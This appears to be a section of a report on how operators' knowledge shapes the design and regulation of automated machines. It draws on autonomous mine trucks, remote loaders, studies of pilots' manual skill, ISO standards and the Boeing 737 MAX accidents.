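Driverless fleets have grown a great deal since the period these records cover. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks at Australia's Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes. Nordqvist's *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads* (2026) reports that the Chinese technology company CiDi has a fleet of more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. Both figures show that exposure has increased, but calculating an incident rate would also require the number of incidents and the hours driven.

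Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for detailed incident information around the world but could get it only from Australia. By GlobalData's count, China now has more autonomous haul trucks than any other country. Chinese mines may have different roads, weather and working practices, so the Australian records are a poor guide to how often trucks slide there.

The truck manufacturer Caterpillar makes the strongest safety claim. According to the industry website OpenAutonomy (2025), Caterpillar has reported no lost-time injuries (injuries that keep someone off work) in 90 million miles of driving by more than 550 autonomous trucks. This is impressive, but it doesn't mean the risk is zero. If such injuries happened once every 30 million miles on average, a fleet would have about a 5% chance of covering 90 million miles without one. The claim also doesn't cover slides and near misses, which were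 operators' main complaints.

WorkSafe WA's *Reportable incidents*, a special edition on vehicles at mines, lists interactions between vehicles, equipment and pedestrians as leading factors in incidents that could have been very serious. Its advice is for mines in general, so drivers getting in each other's way is an old problem, and automation has changed how it happens more than created it.

### What pilots say about their skills and how they fly

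Incident records are less useful for checking whether automation erodes manual skill, because a pilot or driver whose skill has faded may not need it for years. Accidents can also have several causes. In 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying by hand on the approach to Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew later turned on the autopilot and did not realise that it was adjusting the tail to push the nose up. The crash killed 264 people. Better hand-flying might have helped, but the crew's main difficulty seems to have been understanding the automation.

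Pilots disagree about how far their skills have faded. In the survey of Boeing 757 and 767 pilots described earlier, the average answer on possible skill loss was only a little above neutral. In the 1998 Australian survey, 43% of pilots said their manual flying had declined since they moved to advanced aircraft. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen, an Airbus A320 captain, compared such opinions with performance by testing 30 US airline pilots in a simulator and asking them about their skills.

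The pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without a briefing. They controlled the thrust themselves and read the aircraft's speed, heading, tilt and rate of climb from separate instruments. They could not use the map or the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer. A qualified check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 met the standard for the US airline transport pilot licence, 3 meant small errors that the pilot promptly corrected, and 2 meant large errors lasting more than ten seconds.

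AeroSafety World published the average grades with the article:

| Manoeuvre | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Takeoff | 3.20 |
| Missed approach (abandoning a landing and climbing away) | 3.07 |
| Engine failure late in the takeoff run | 3.03 |
| Approach to land by instruments | 2.97 |
| Holding pattern (circling while waiting for clearance) | 2.37 |

All five averages were below the licence standard. Yet every pilot strongly or somewhat agreed that they could fly a takeoff, an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach in this way. Gillen concluded that the pilots had a false sense of confidence.

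This is slightly unfair to the pilots, because they were asked whether they could fly the manoeuvres, not whether they could meet the licence standard. The average score for those four manoeuvres was just above 3, so the typical pilot completed them with small errors. 79% of the pilots also agreed that their instrument skills had declined over time. They seem to have been right about the decline but to have underestimated its size.

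The pilots may have overestimated their skills because of how they practised. Four in five strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, and 79% said they often practised basic instrument skills. But a pilot can fly by hand while following the flight director, which combines the readings and shows where to steer. This maintains skill in moving the controls but gives little practice in working out what to do from separate instruments. The pilots received their lowest grade on the holding pattern, which pilots rarely if ever fly from those instruments alone.

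Pilots of smaller airliners performed only about as well as pilots of large long-haul aircraft, despite making more takeoffs and landings. They might make 12 to 15 in a 20-hour assignment, compared with about two for the long-haul pilots. Gillen noted that the long-haul pilots had more experience of older aircraft, which may have made up for their lack of recent practice. Most takeoffs and landings may also give little practice in the skill he tested. With only 18 pilots in one group and 12 in the other, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

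Gillen tested each pilot only once, so he did not observe a decline. The pilots must once have met the standard for their licence, but they probably prepared for that test, and they had no briefing before Gillen's. Testing the same pilots at intervals, or comparing them with pilots of less automated aircraft, would be more convincing. The test also dates from 2010, so its results may not apply to pilots trained since then.

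Gillen also did not show that low grades lead to accidents. In the previous ten years, one of the airlines in the study had two instrument failures that forced crews to fly in much the same way, and both crews landed safely. Two cases are too few to be reassuring, but they suggest that a pilot below the licence standard can still land safely. Pilots who say their skills are fading are probably right, and an airline should not rely on confident pilots to judge how much practice they need.

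### Manual skill at mines

The evidence on miners is much thinner. Only one of the 61 Western Australian incidents seems a likely example of lost manual skill. In February 2018, a worker drove an autonomous truck a short distance by hand while inspecting and calibrating it, then parked it, and it rolled forward into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that the worker may have lost some driving skill. An experienced driver can also fail to secure a truck, so this incident alone is weak evidence of lost skill.

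Lost skill may matter more for drillers. Underground drillers who take over from an automated drill only in difficult ground get little practice in easy ground, which is the problem Bainbridge described. The Western Australian incident summaries don't show whether this has made drilling more dangerous, because all eight drill incidents in them involved surface rigs. Six happened while the drill was moving between locations, and the other two involved smoke or fire.

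A mine could run a test like Gillen's cheaply. It could ask workers who recover stopped trucks to drive down a wet ramp and park on a slope in a simulator, and compare them with people who still drive every day. Repeating the test each year would show whether the recovery workers' skills were fading, so the mine wouldn't have to find out from an accident.

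## How operators' knowledge has changed designs

The Jimblebar records support what operators said about slippery roads and trucks in unexpected places. But a correct complaint changes a machine only if someone who can alter the design acts on it. The fullest account of this happening is a 2017 University of Queensland case study of Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in New South Wales that runs semi-autonomous loaders underground. The study draws on a visit to the mine and interviews with operators and other staff. One of its four authors managed the mine's automation project.

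### Northparkes on its third attempt

The mine had been trying since 1998 to run its loaders by remote control, and later to automate them. It began installing a system made by Sandvik in 2010, and this third attempt succeeded.

Early in the project, representatives of everyone affected spent three days working out how automation would change each task at the mine. They found that it would affect every job underground. Loaders could keep working through shift changes, which gave crews more time for the handover, but nobody could pass through an area where the loaders were running.

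Operators kept a list of problems and a "wish list" of improvements, and the mine sent both to the system's designers. Specialists from the manufacturer stayed at the mine, so the designers could respond quickly. The specialists' presence probably also avoided some of the difficulty Polanyi described, because an operator who can't explain what is wrong with a screen can point to it while an engineer watches.

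### From a spinning wheel to a coloured icon

The on-screen warning about wheel spin, mentioned earlier, is a good example of how a problem became a design change:

1. **Observation.** Spinning was damaging the loaders' wheels, but operators filling a bucket by remote control found it hard to tell when it was happening.
2. **Hazard.** Too much pressure on the bucket could start the wheels slipping. The harm was to the machine, since the mine kept people out of the area.
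3. **Sensor.** The project added a sensor to the loader to detect wheel slip.
4. **Display.** The operator's screen already had a small drawing of the loader beside the video. The wheels in the drawing now changed colour when the real ones slipped.
5. **Check.** The case study concludes that operators could use this information to reduce damage, but it gives no figures for damage before and after the change.

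The missing figures matter because a warning can fail even if its sensor works. An operator watching the rock pile in the video may not notice a colour change beside it. The mine could have compared wheel damage per thousand bucket loads before and after the design change.

It is also unclear who discovered the problem. Operators could not easily see the wheels spin, so a mechanic may have found the damage first. The operators may have contributed mainly by explaining what their screens did not show.

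### Walls, alarms and dust

Loaders were also hitting the tunnel walls while operators drove them by remote control. The loaders already had laser scanners for steering themselves in autonomous mode, and someone suggested using the same scanners during remote driving. The designers made the scanned walls on the screen change colour as the loader came close, and made the loader brake by itself before it hit them.

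The automatic brake is the more reliable half of this change because it works even if the operator is looking elsewhere. A similar margin around the walls had made automation impractical at the mine with the spiral tunnel, so the feature may not suit every layout.

In the change most relevant to safety, designers reduced the number of alarms. Operators previously had to acknowledge every fault message, including many that mattered only to engineers setting up the system. They became so used to dismissing messages that at least one operator failed to react to a critical error, with potentially serious consequences.

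This was a sensible response to the same habit that haul-truck drivers had developed with their proximity alarm. But an alarm that operators consider a nuisance may be the only sign of a rare fault, so someone needs to check each one against the hazard analysis before removing it. The case study does not describe how the designers chose which alarms to remove.

The mine made some fixes without the manufacturer. Crews dumped water on dusty cameras and scanners, and the mine's engineers fitted an emergency-stop sensor under the loader. These fixes could reach the loaders sooner than a new product would, but another mine with the same machines and dust would have had to find its own solution.

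The case study recommends giving operators as much flexibility as possible, but concedes that this may conflict with engineers' tendency to restrict what operators can do. Engineers have good reason to restrict control over safety functions. At a surface mine, a software error allowed a control-room operator to bypass an interlock and tip a truck's load at a closed crusher. Crews should not be able to switch off such protections, although they can safely choose how to clean a camera.

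### How much credit the operators deserve

The changes to the screens and alarms at Northparkes count at least as changes at one site, the second of the four possible results of an operator's observation. They would also count as product changes if Sandvik offered them to other customers, but the case study does not report whether it did.

It is harder to say how much operators' involvement contributed to the success of the third attempt, because the case study does not compare that attempt with the two earlier ones and the technology had probably improved since 1998. Management may also have mattered. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that automating loaders requires a strong mandate from senior management, because production falls temporarily during the change.

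The mine's daily output rose by 23%. The case study attributes this to benefits such as the loaders working through blasting and shift changes, which they could have done even with poorer screens. The operators' lists probably made the system better and less tiring to use, but there is no good evidence that the project would have failed without the lists.

### Complaints that changed little

Operators elsewhere had less influence. At the underground metal mine with the automated ore train, a new control system brought a new control-room interface. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that the interface was a step backwards and that its designers had ignored operators' feedback. Someone in the control room had once mistakenly overloaded the hoist that lifts ore up the shaft, with serious consequences, although nobody was nearby. The researchers did not connect this event with the new interface.

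People can also dislike a new screen because they are used to the old one. The designers could have checked whether this explained the complaints by having operators do the same tasks on both screens and counting the errors, but they ignored the complaints instead.

At surface mines with driverless trucks, people pointed out faults in the control-room screens. They could send feedback to the designers, but generally expected any change to take a long time. Some delay may be justified, because the makers of truck software supply many mines, each of which has to test updates for new errors. The Northparkes designers, by contrast, were adjusting the system with their own specialists on site. A manufacturer can still tell operators what it has decided, which would have helped the Chinese safety driver whose reports about an intersection seemed to disappear.

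The suggestion that drill designers should spend more time on site came from a similar frustration. People still had to take over in difficult ground, change the drill bits and move the machine between locations. A designer who spent a few shifts with drillers would soon have learned how much of their skill goes into drilling bad ground. Automating that work would still not have been easy, because the drill would need some way to sense the rock.

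Haight and Burgess-Limerick do not report that any of these complaints led even to a new procedure, the first of the four results.

Designers can avoid some of this delay by letting operators correct the machine's information during a shift. At Northparkes, an operator who learned that a stretch of tunnel had deteriorated could mark it on the screen and set a lower top speed for it. Stahl, Donmez and Jamieson proposed something similar for the dispatch software at the Nevada gold mine, arguing that it should use the driver as a sensor. This was only a proposal, but it suits knowledge that is out of date by the next day.

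### A joint approach to manufacturers

A single mine has limited influence over a company that sells trucks worldwide. Leveritt (2009), in *EMESRT*, explains that mining companies, and even individual mines, used to demand customised designs. Manufacturers could not meet all these demands at a competitive price, so they built machines to basic standards. Dealers then modified the machines for each mine, which delayed delivery.

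In 2006 a group of mining companies formed the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table to present manufacturers with a common view. The group described the problems people had with machines, such as falls, fires and confusing controls, and left the solutions to the manufacturers. Fifteen companies belonged to it by 2012, when it launched a process for evaluating designs before its members bought them. *EDEEP* (2012) describes three steps:

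1. **List the tasks.** Designers, or others who know the machine, list every operating and maintenance task and estimate how often people do it. For each task, they consider 20 unwanted events, such as a fall, a collision or a failure to respond to an alarm. They rate the worst reasonable outcome of each event and use the scores to decide which tasks need closer study.
2. **Assess the important tasks with people from mines.** A team that includes experienced operators and maintenance workers breaks each task into steps, including likely departures from the manual. It rates the risk at each step and looks for design changes that would reduce it.
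3. **Inform buyers.** The manufacturer sets out the remaining risks and the machine's safety features in a standard format, so that mining companies can compare machines.

The second step is a task-based risk assessment. It starts from what people do, while a conventional analysis may start from the machine's parts. People from mines must take part in the process, and the manufacturer's service staff cannot take their place.

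The paper illustrates the reason with roof bolting, in which a miner drills into the roof of a coal mine and fixes a bolt there to support it. A designer might describe this as ten steps, from fetching the bolt to lowering the drill. Experienced roof bolters would probably add what they do when the drill steel gets stuck. This is part of the work as done, and someone could be hurt doing it.

Operators' estimates can also change what the manufacturer has to do. Suppose a stuck drill steel could injure someone badly enough to keep them off work. If the team expects this never to happen during the machine's life, the process ranks the risk as moderate. If roof bolters report that it happens more than twice a year, the risk becomes critical. The team cannot rely only on warnings, training or procedures for a high or critical risk, so the roof bolters' information would create pressure to change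 the design.

The list of tasks is the weak point. The paper suggests compiling it from operating and service manuals and says people from mines need not be involved at this stage. A job that workers have improvised, such as dumping water on a dusty scanner, may therefore be missing from the list, and the operators who join in the second step might never discuss it.

### Whether the Round Table altered machines

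The best evidence of a design change concerns how drivers climb into haul trucks. In an article for a mining safety magazine, Burgess-Limerick cites a finding that about a quarter of haul-truck injuries in the United States over five years involved a slip, trip or fall, most often while the person was getting off the truck. In 2009 a driver in Western Australia died after falling while cleaning her truck's window. Manufacturers later replaced ladders with stairways, and Burgess-Limerick credits the Round Table with encouraging this "in part at least".

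Trials of the risk assessment method that the Round Table later built into its buying process also changed designs. According to *EDEEP*, these trials led to better access to machines and moved parts that mechanics often replace. The paper described the full buying process at its launch, too early to show whether the process had changed any machines.

Leveritt reported in 2009 that Caterpillar, Hitachi and LeTourneau had used the Round Table's problem descriptions in new design concepts, but conceded that it was "too soon" to judge the group by new machines. *Improving Equipment Design through Industry-OEM Engagement* (Miskin, 2014) listed design improvements "in various equipment" among the group's successes but did not identify them.

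All of these accounts come from people who worked for the Round Table, one of its member companies or the university centre that supported it. The stairways are still convincing evidence of a product change, the third of the four results, because anyone can see whether a truck has them. It is less clear how much credit operators deserve. Injury records had already shown that access was dangerous, and other firms were selling replacement access systems for older trucks, so the manufacturers also had a commercial reason to act. The Round Table's contribution was probably its members' buying power.

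Operators' observations do not always lead to design changes. *Safe design of mobile construction and mining equipment* (2013) describes problems with the cab and its controls that researchers found by working with novice, intermediate and expert operators. It presents these only as points that "may be considered" in future designs.

Stairways and the position of spare parts have little to do with automation, but by 2014 the Round Table had moved on to vehicle collisions. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues later used its framework to consider the new ways automated equipment can fail. Automation is a harder subject because a designer can see that a ladder is steep but may need an operator to explain why a truck's next move is confusing.

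### Four methods tried on three mining cases

The questions a team asks determine which parts of their knowledge operators share. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues (2022) compared four methods of hazard analysis (*Predicting Human-System Interaction Risks Associated with Autonomous Systems in Mining*). They held three one-day workshops in 2021, on driverless haul trucks, an automated longwall and a remotely controlled processing plant. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each one.

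| Method | Main question | Experience in the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard analysis | What could go wrong, why, and with what result? | Familiar to participants and easy to use |
| Failure mode and effects criticality analysis | How could each part fail, and how serious would it be? | Somewhat harder to apply to people than to equipment |
| System theoretic process analysis (STPA) | When could a command or action be unsafe, for instance because of its timing? | The diagram of who controls what took time to draw but clarified the interactions |
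| Strategies analysis for enhancing resilience (SAfER) | What do people look for, and how might they decide what to do? | Gave new insights, but no group completed it |

In December 2019, two driverless trucks moved as workers walked up to them. Analysts using different methods might ask different questions about this case. An analyst studying failures might ask what happens if the communications trailer breaks down, and find that the trucks stop safely. One using STPA might ask whether deactivating a nearby vehicle could be unsafe while someone is beside a waiting truck. One using SAfER might ask how a worker tells a waiting truck from a suspended one, and whether the worker would always check the lights.

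SAfER seems particularly well suited to revealing how people actually do the work. It prompts the team to consider that people may put off a task, guess, copy what worked last time or follow the procedure. The team then decides whether the design should promote, prevent or tolerate each of these. An operator may find it easier to talk about shortcuts when the method treats them as normal.

SAfER scored highest for overall effectiveness in Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues' full report, *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, but the researchers found no method significantly more effective than the others. They suggested starting with the diagram from STPA and adding an expanded version of SAfER that also ranks the risks.

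Their comparison measured what participants thought of the methods but did not test whether the methods found the right hazards, and the sites were hypothetical. Each method got 75 minutes, and STPA came last, when people were probably tired. A stronger test would give several groups a description of a mine as it was before its accidents and count how many of those accidents each method helped them foresee. It should include control-room operators and water-cart drivers, because a workshop of managers and engineers could miss much of what those workers know.

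No design changed as a result of the workshops. Haight and Burgess-Limerick do cite the successful use of STPA in developing automated bulldozers and haulage, but they do not say whether operators took part.

### Collecting knowledge in software

Software could collect operators' knowledge as they work, instead of relying on what a few people can recall in a one-day workshop. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-year effort to develop assistants that factory workers could use to share what they knew about problems with production machines. The researchers began with simulated assistants, moved on to voice assistants connected to a live production line, and finally tried chatbots based on large language models. They analysed the views of 40 operators and managers, with interviews at two factories.

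The researchers concluded that the assistants could help factories solve production problems faster, but they also found several objections:

- Workers could be under surveillance. A record of questions and answers might, for instance, show a manager who was struggling.
- Contributing knowledge took effort, on top of the work of running the machines.
- Some kinds of knowledge were difficult to share through an assistant, which also had shortcomings compared with talking to a colleague.

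Sharing knowledge in this way also caused tensions between operators and managers. The researchers note that factory managers often insist on being present when researchers talk to workers, which can make workers less open. More workers may therefore object to surveillance than say so in these interviews. A factory could reduce the worry by removing names from the records and agreeing with workers on who may read them.

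Kernan Freire and colleagues deliberately concentrated on explicit knowledge, which people can readily put into words, so their assistants did not solve the problem of tacit knowledge. A worker can tell a chatbot which part to clean when a machine jams, but may not be able to explain how the machine sounds just before it does. The researchers mention an earlier project in which factory workers recorded videos of their solutions. A video could preserve more of a skill than a written note, although a novice might still not know what to look or listen for.

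Xerox's Eureka project is an encouraging precedent for sharing explicit knowledge. It let service engineers collect, check and share solutions to machine problems, and reportedly saved the company $100 million. The engineers helped design the system, and local champions encouraged their colleagues to use it.

Both systems mainly help the next person deal with the same fault, so they resemble new procedures or training, the first of the four results. They could also help designers. If workers look up the same fix every week, the machine probably needs a better design, and a record of how often they look it up would be good evidence to send to the manufacturer.

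## What standards and regulators require of designers

The Northparkes mine voluntarily sent its operators' lists of problems to the loaders' designers. Standards or regulations could require every manufacturer to ask operators what they know, but most of the ones for mining machines only recommend it. Aviation regulators have gone further, with a binding rule on equipment that leads pilots into error. Yet two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed that a manufacturer could still rely on poorly tested assumptions about pilots.

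### "Shall" and "should"

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the general standard for designing safe machines, ISO 12100. In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A manufacturer can disregard a "should" and still claim to meet the standard.

According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, ISO 12100 requires designers to identify the tasks that people will do with a machine and all the reasonably foreseeable hazards of those tasks. The standard recommends, but does not require, that designers draw on the experience of people who use similar machines and, where practicable, discuss the work with the machine's future users.

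The difference could matter for a hazard such as the wet ramp. A truck designer might list road watering as a task, assume that the water cart leaves the ramp only damp, and conclude that a slide is unlikely. That analysis would arguably satisfy the requirement even if the designer never showed it to a water-cart driver, who could have said how wet the ramps get.

ISO also publishes a guide to applying the standard, ISO/TR 14121-2, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024). Its recommendations, which are not mandatory, are close to what researchers on operators' knowledge would want. The team assessing the risks should include people who have operated and maintained the machine, and people who understand human factors, meaning how human abilities and limits affect work with machines. Designers should also consider that the quickest way to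 do a task may differ from the way in the manual, which is the gap between work as imagined and work as done.

Even the requirements in a standard, which use the word "shall", bind a manufacturer only if a law, a regulator or a contract makes the standard compulsory. European law gives manufacturers a strong incentive to follow some standards voluntarily. If the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A manufacturer can get this benefit by meeting the standard's requirements and does not have to follow its recommendations.

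### The standard for autonomous mining machines

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), usually known as ISO 17757, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines at mines and earth-moving sites. Manufacturers must assess risks according to the principles of ISO 12100, which recommends consulting users but does not require it.

Several of the technical requirements that Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe deal with hazards that operators have met:

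- The machine must show which mode it is in.
- A single human error must not be able to change the mode unintentionally and create a danger.
- If the system relies on a map of the terrain for safety, it must check that the map is still valid and keep the machine safe if it is not.
- If the machine's object detection falls below the minimum standard, the system must keep the machine safe and inform the person supervising it.

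A machine can meet such a requirement and still mislead people. The two trucks that moved as workers approached them in December 2019 had mode lights, but the workers did not look at the lights. If a designer had asked field workers how they decide that a truck is safe to board, the designer might have found that workers often judge by whether it is standing still.

The manufacturer's own risk assessment also determines much of what ISO 17757 requires, including the minimum standard for object detection. If the assessment overlooks the risk of a truck braking for a tumbleweed on a wet road, ISO 17757 has no separate test that would reveal the omission.

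One of its annexes lists ways autonomous systems can fail. Haight and Burgess-Limerick object that the list neglects accidents in which every part works as intended, such as the 2018 collision with the restarted truck. They also found little guidance on controlling the hazards of supervision, such as sending a machine the wrong command or using the wrong map.

### Western Australia's code of practice

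Western Australia's mining regulator published its code of practice on autonomous mining in 2015, and ISO later drew on it for an annex to ISO 17757. Under the code's guidance, suppliers of automation are responsible for telling the companies that use it about any risks that remain after design. Those companies are responsible for consulting and training workers and investigating incidents.

The code begins with three questions about what incidents could happen, how much harm they could do, and which controls would be effective. Haight and Burgess-Limerick prefer this to starting with equipment failures. The code's example incidents include a loss of traction, an unintended switch between modes, and someone remotely restarting a vehicle in an unsuitable place.

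The regulator had therefore listed the wet-road hazard in a code before the slides of 2016, 2017 and 2018. Some of the code's examples probably came from incidents that companies had already reported to the regulator. It is unclear whether operators' own accounts contributed. The listing did not prevent the slides, perhaps because the code left each company to decide how to control the hazard.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick mainly criticise the code for neglecting people. It says that risk assessors need to know the site, its working processes and the autonomous system, but doesn't say that they need to understand human behaviour. It also calls for "user acceptance testing" before a system enters service, but doesn't require the real users to take part. Project engineers could do the testing instead, and the control-room operators might not see the screens until their first shift.

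The code mentions human factors among the things for companies to address in daily operation. "This is too little, and too late!" the two researchers write, because designers have made most of their decisions by then.

The criticism of acceptance testing seems fair. The criticism of risk assessment is somewhat harsh, because the code does tell companies to consult workers. Burgess-Limerick has also promoted human systems integration, the remedy the two researchers propose, for some years. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues repeated the criticism in May 2024, but this is not independent support, because one of the two researchers was involved.

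### Rules in other mining regions

Other mining regions have produced their own documents, many of them based on the Western Australian code. Haight and Burgess-Limerick's review includes these four:

| Place | Kind of document | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Guideline on meeting legal duties | Risk assessments must consider every foreseeable way that people could interact with autonomous machines |
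| Queensland | Guidance for coal mines | Risk management needs input from many people, including control-room staff and the miners who do the tasks |
| Alberta | Approval process | The company must supply a letter from the manufacturer confirming compliance with ISO 17757 |
| British Columbia | Mining law, with a guideline | Anyone who enters commands or information into an autonomous system must do so in a way that ensures safe operation |

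Queensland has the clearest statement that designers and companies need to hear from workers, but it is only guidance. Alberta's approval process makes ISO 17757 compulsory in practice, although the recommendation to consult users is presumably still optional.

The law in British Columbia puts a duty on the operators themselves. According to the province's explanatory notes, the duty covers people who assign tasks to trucks, restart them or build the digital map. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that it is unclear whether it also covers the people who wrote the software. A control-room operator could therefore have a legal duty to prevent a hazard caused by a design that nobody consulted them about.

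The United States requires mining companies to seek miners' input on equipment safety, but not on equipment design. In December 2023 the Mine Safety and Health Administration issued a rule requiring mining companies to have a written safety programme for surface mobile equipment, such as haul trucks and loaders, and to develop and update it with input from miners and their representatives. Because the rule applies to mining companies and not to manufacturers, a miner's warning is more likely to change how equipment is used than how it is designed.

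### Standards for reliable control systems

Manufacturers also follow functional safety standards, which concern whether the safety-related parts of a control system work reliably. The most general of these, IEC 61508, requires designers to consider "all relevant human factor issues" when they identify hazards. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that it gives little guidance on how to do so.

ISO 19014, which covers the control systems of earth-moving machinery, recommends that an operator join the team that analyses the control system. But under the standard, a warning that works only if someone reacts to it does not count as a safety-related part of that system. Designers can therefore meet the standard without finding out whether operators will notice an alarm or have learned to ignore it, as drivers at one gold mine did with their proximity warnings.

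For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) deals with this problem more directly. It covers hazards that arise even when nothing has failed, for instance because sensors misread a situation or the design confuses or overloads the user. Phantom braking seems to be one of these hazards. Haight and Burgess-Limerick do not report whether the standard has improved any vehicle, but its scope fits operators' complaints better than a list of component failures does.

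### Revisions up to 2026

ISO reviewed ISO 17757 in 2024 and confirmed it without a new edition, so the 2019 text remains current.

The revision of ISO 12100 has been slow. National standards bodies voted on one draft in early 2025 and on a second at the end of that year. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the second vote was negative. *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, invited comments on a third draft until 14 September 2026.

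The second draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds material on artificial intelligence, remote control, software updates and cybersecurity. Its list of main changes does not mention consulting operators, but the draft does add ISO/TR 14121-2 to the documents whose content can form part of the standard's requirements. More designers might then notice the advice to include experienced operators, but they would still not have to follow it, because it is worded as "should".

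A new ISO project comes closest to a reply to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, although ISO does not present it as one. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (ISO 25366), a working draft, sets out a method for using recognised human factors techniques to check automated control systems. According to DIN's *Earth-moving machinery*, the project began in September 2025 and belongs to a working group on collision awareness and avoidance. ISO registered a second working draft on 12 June 2026.

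A standard of this kind could fill much of the gap in acceptance testing, particularly if it required tests with the people who will do the work. The published summary does not make clear whether it will. It refers to systems that "replace or enhance operator performance", so the method may compare the machine with a human driver instead of testing whether people can work safely with the machine.

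### From pilots' complaints to aviation rules

Surveys had documented pilots' problems with autopilot modes by 1993, and a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) team published a report on them in 1996. A second group, which included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and the main US pilots' union, updated that work in the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013).

The 2013 report describes what followed from the first one. The FAA updated its rules for autopilots and added a rule on equipment design that contributes to crew errors. Many airlines put more emphasis on modes in training, and many wrote a policy on using automation. The design rule is a clear example of a binding rule, the fourth result of an operator's observation. Pilots' reports probably contributed to it, but so did accident investigations, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

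The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group examined accidents, incident reports that crews filed with NASA, observations of normal flights, and interviews with manufacturers and airlines. It made 18 recommendations. The covering letter refers to 29 findings, but the executive summary numbers only 28.

The group found that pilots still made errors because they were confused about modes, 17 years after the first report. It also found that pilots often prevent accidents and that the aviation system depends on this. Yet it found very few sources of data about these successes, because most safety records describe what went wrong. A designer who relies on those records may therefore not know which of the pilots' habits keep the aircraft safe.

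The group's main recommendation on modes was that airlines improve training and procedures in the near term. In the longer term, it wanted manufacturers to reduce the number and complexity of modes and give pilots clearer feedback when a mode changes. For flight computers, it similarly proposed better documents and training first, and research on new designs later.

### Training plans three years later

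The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use* (2016) examined how much pilot training had changed. Auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned pilot monitoring, which is checking the flight path, the automation and the other pilot's actions.

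This figure may make the training look worse than it was, because a plan can cover monitoring without the word appearing in it. Eight of the nine airlines addressed monitoring in their courses on teamwork and decision-making. The auditors considered this insufficient because the courses gave pilots little guidance on how to divide their attention between tasks.

In November 2013 the FAA issued a training rule that required airlines to include monitoring in their procedures and in some simulator sessions. Airlines had until 2019 to comply, and they did not have to assess how well pilots monitored. Monitoring is hard to grade because a pilot who is watching carefully may look much like one who is not. FAA inspectors told auditors they did not know how to judge it beyond listening for the calls that pilots make to each other.

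The FAA had also issued an alert in January 2013 that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later it had not found out whether airlines had done so. Meanwhile, seven of the ten busiest US airports had significantly increased their use of arrival routes that aircraft usually fly with automation, which left pilots fewer chances to practise flying by hand.

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also cited the simulator test in which airline pilots scored below the licence standard on basic manoeuvres. But by 2016, evidence about fading skills had led mostly to advice and to a rule that was not yet in force.

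### The Boeing 737 MAX

The new design rule on crew error took effect in the United States in 2013, a year after Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The function relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

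In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The accidents killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from the sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and counter it. If it continued, they would follow an existing procedure for a tail that moves by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by simulating the tail movement for its test pilots, but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, the failure also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, as well as alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had several problems to recognise at once.

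The 2013 working group had recommended that designers document early how they expect people to use their equipment. That would not have been enough in Boeing's case, because the company had explicit assumptions about pilots but needed to test them more realistically.

Most pilots could not warn anyone about MCAS because they did not know it existed. The FAA had let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual, and pilots who already flew the previous 737 did not need simulator training for the MAX. After the first crash, a US captain complained to NASA's reporting system that pilots were flying the aircraft without adequate training or documentation. The MAX manual left out a whole function, a larger omission than the single rule missing from the manual for the airliner that Degani and Heymann studied.

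The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft. They switched off the tail's electric motor and completed the flight. In the maintenance log, they recorded the airspeed and altitude disagreements but not the shaking control column or the switches they had used. With a fuller entry, the aircraft might have stayed on the ground, or the next crew might have known what to do.

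The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said manufacturers who assume pilots will respond promptly to a failure should consider every alert the failure could set off. It also said the FAA should work with human factors experts to develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots' responses, and should develop standards for systems that help crews decide which problem to deal with first.

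Several changes followed:

- **The aircraft.** In November 2020 the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could activate. Pilots now had to train in a simulator.
- **Disclosure.** In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's critical controls without a pilot's command.
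- **Alerts.** The same law set a deadline of December 2022, after which new airliners would need a modern system for alerting the crew. Congress then exempted the remaining versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.
- **Safety assessments.** In 2024 the FAA revised its rules on how manufacturers assess aircraft systems. The revision dealt largely with failures that stay hidden until a second failure occurs.

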